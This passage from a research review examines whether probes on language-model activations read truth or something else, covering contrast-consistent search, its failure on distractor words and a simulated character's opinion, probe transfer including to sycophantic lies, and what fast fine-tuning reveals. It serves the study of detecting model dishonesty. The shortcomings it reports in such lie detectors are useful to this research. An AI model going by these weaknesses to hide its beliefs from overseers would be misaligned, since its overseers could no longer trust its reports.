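The first term is large if the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second is large if both are close to 0.5. The second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't fall.

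The method uses correct answers once. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment scored better on the test set. That choice supplies one bit of information, which on 400 test questions would raise the expected score of pure guessing from 50% to about 52%, far too little to explain the results. Because training uses no other answers, the probe also cannot learn the task by trial and error.

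But without labels, nothing specifies which property the probe should find. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give zero loss. Assign each question q a value h(q) of 1 or 0, even by coin toss, and set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. For 600 training questions there are 2^600 such properties, only one of which is truth.

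The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express all of these properties, but Cover's theorem suggests that it can come close for nearly all of them with 600 questions in a single phrasing and representations of 4,096 numbers. Which property the probe finds then depends on the training procedure and on which features stand out in the representations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The resulting probes did no better than chance at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the random word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes learned her opinion. When the prompt only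 described her general attitude, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it differed from the truth.

Principal component analysis and clustering, two standard methods that don't use logical consistency, behaved similarly. This suggests that the consistency requirement contributes little and that the probes mostly follow whatever varies most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference, which is between the "Yes" and "No" endings, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

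The probe reads Alice's opinion, which the network represents, and the experimenter mistakes it for the network's knowledge. This differs from a probe memorising or computing the answers itself. Labels reduce the risk because the truth and Alice's opinion differ on the training questions. The risk remains when the two agree on every question that people can label, as with the translator and the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later label-free methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

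### Whether truth probes work on new topics

If a probe has found truth, it should work on topics it wasn't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests this with supervised linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four, but worked on only some earlier tests of honesty. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in a setting that inverts what is expected of the model.

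A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them, and the paper presents this as evidence of a general truth direction. The probe could have found such a direction, or it could be adding together several separate features, just as a linear probe can add two stored numbers. Training the probe on all but one type and testing it on the one left out would help to distinguish these explanations.

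A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, which means they systematically classified true statements as false and false ones as true. This would happen if the probes detected whether the words in a statement belong together, since "Paris" and "France" still belong together in "Paris is not in France." Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated statements. A high score on held-out statements of the same kind therefore can't show whether a probe reads truth or association.

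The baseline for a transfer test can be far from chance. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) computes this baseline by training a classifier on the wording alone and applying it to the new dataset. When trained and tested on the same collection of true and false statements, the classifier did little better than guessing on most collections. But after training on statements that one number is larger than another, it got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the truth of a statement about the same two numbers, so anything the classifier had learned about the numbers led it to the wrong answer.

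On the same transfer, probes published by Marks and Tegmark in 2023 had an accuracy of 0.07 on a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 and 0.55 on the 70-billion version. An accuracy of 0.55 is little better than guessing, but it is far above the wording-only score of zero, which suggests that the larger model's representations contained something about truth that the wording didn't supply. A probe that tracked truth regardless of wording would score much higher.

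### What fast learning shows about prior knowledge

Fine-tuning raises the same question about ordinary models, because people often take quick improvement as a sign that the model already had the knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how reliable this sign is. They trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was right.

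The model's single best answer was right for 2.8% of terms before training and 71.9% after 20 passes through the data. Terms with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, and the others took 11.4. This weak prior knowledge predicted faster learning even after allowing for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature.

The reverse inference, from fast learning to prior knowledge, is much weaker. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge, 69.7% of those without it, and 71.9% overall, which implies that only about 8% of the terms had latent knowledge. The model learned the terms without it fastest around the fourth pass, at 9.7% of them per pass. Even if it was still learning the others at their peak rate of 21.1% then, they would make up only about 15% of the newly learned terms. Someone who took learning within four passes as proof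 of prior knowledge would therefore usually be wrong. Latent knowledge of some terms may have been too weak to detect, since an answer with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 50 samples about 60% of the time.

Training had supplied the answers to all 800 terms, so the model could have memorised every one. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological processes, molecular functions and parts of cells, and tested it on terms they had left out. Of 379 left-out terms that it initially got wrong, the model gave the right code for only 22 (5.8%) at some point during training. This happened more often for terms of which the model had latent knowledge. The codes are close to arbitrary, so these few cases are better evidence of unlocking than the hundreds of terms the model learned quickly.

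Slow or failed retrieval can be just as misleading. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning a fact from learning to produce it in reply to a particular form of request. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 capitals given only in statements such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same capitals in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all given in statements.

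Both copies completed the new statements correctly more than 99% of the time. They were then tested on list entries of the form "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training. The copy trained only on statements was right 0.0% of the time, while the other copy was right 97.7% of the time. The statements-only copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts.

The facts were nevertheless in its weights. Jang and colleagues took the representation just before the answer from a successful request and inserted it into the failing one, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96%. Representations from requests about a different country's capital (95%), currencies (95%) and populations (93%) worked almost as well. None of these last three could have supplied the missing capital, so the intervention unlocked it.

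The effect of practicing a form of request can also depend little on which facts are used. When the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, the model later answered 64% of list requests about the new capitals correctly. When the first stage used currencies instead, the model answered 90% correctly.

If an ordinary model improves after a few examples, the first thing to check is whether the examples contained the tested answers. If they did, as in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's main experiment, fast improvement is weak evidence of unlocking. If they didn't and the facts are independent, the improvement is good evidence that the facts were already there, but training may have added only a way of answering. Villuri and colleagues saw this with four worked examples in a prompt. Accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples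 had mostly shifted the margins so that zero separated "yes" from "no". Excess description length would be small for this change, as it is for a simple new rule.

For skills, training on unrelated or deliberately wrong answers can partly substitute for independent facts. If a model gets better at real problems after training on wrong solutions in the right format, the training can't have taught it the right method, though it may have taught it how to lay out an answer.

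The table lists the main controls in these studies and those that would do most to settle what remains open.

| Study | Controls used | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Separate test questions; three scores from the model's output | A baseline that sees only the answer's text; output scores fitted with the same labels |
| Villuri and colleagues | New argument structures; the output margin; missing or wrong premises; features of the answer's text | An intervention on what the probe reads |
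| Dingeto | Questions the model doesn't know; steering compared with random directions | A check that known questions aren't easier to guess from their wording |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Held-out items for the main probes; comparison with the model's own rankings | A names-only baseline; new items in the transfer test; an intervention |
| Burns and colleagues | No labels in training; misleading prompts | A competing prominent feature, which Farquhar and colleagues later added |
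| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Sampling before training; terms left out of training | Invented codes that no model could already know |
| Jang and colleagues | Identical training on the facts; practice on wrong or unrelated facts; swapped representations | Facts learned from ordinary text |
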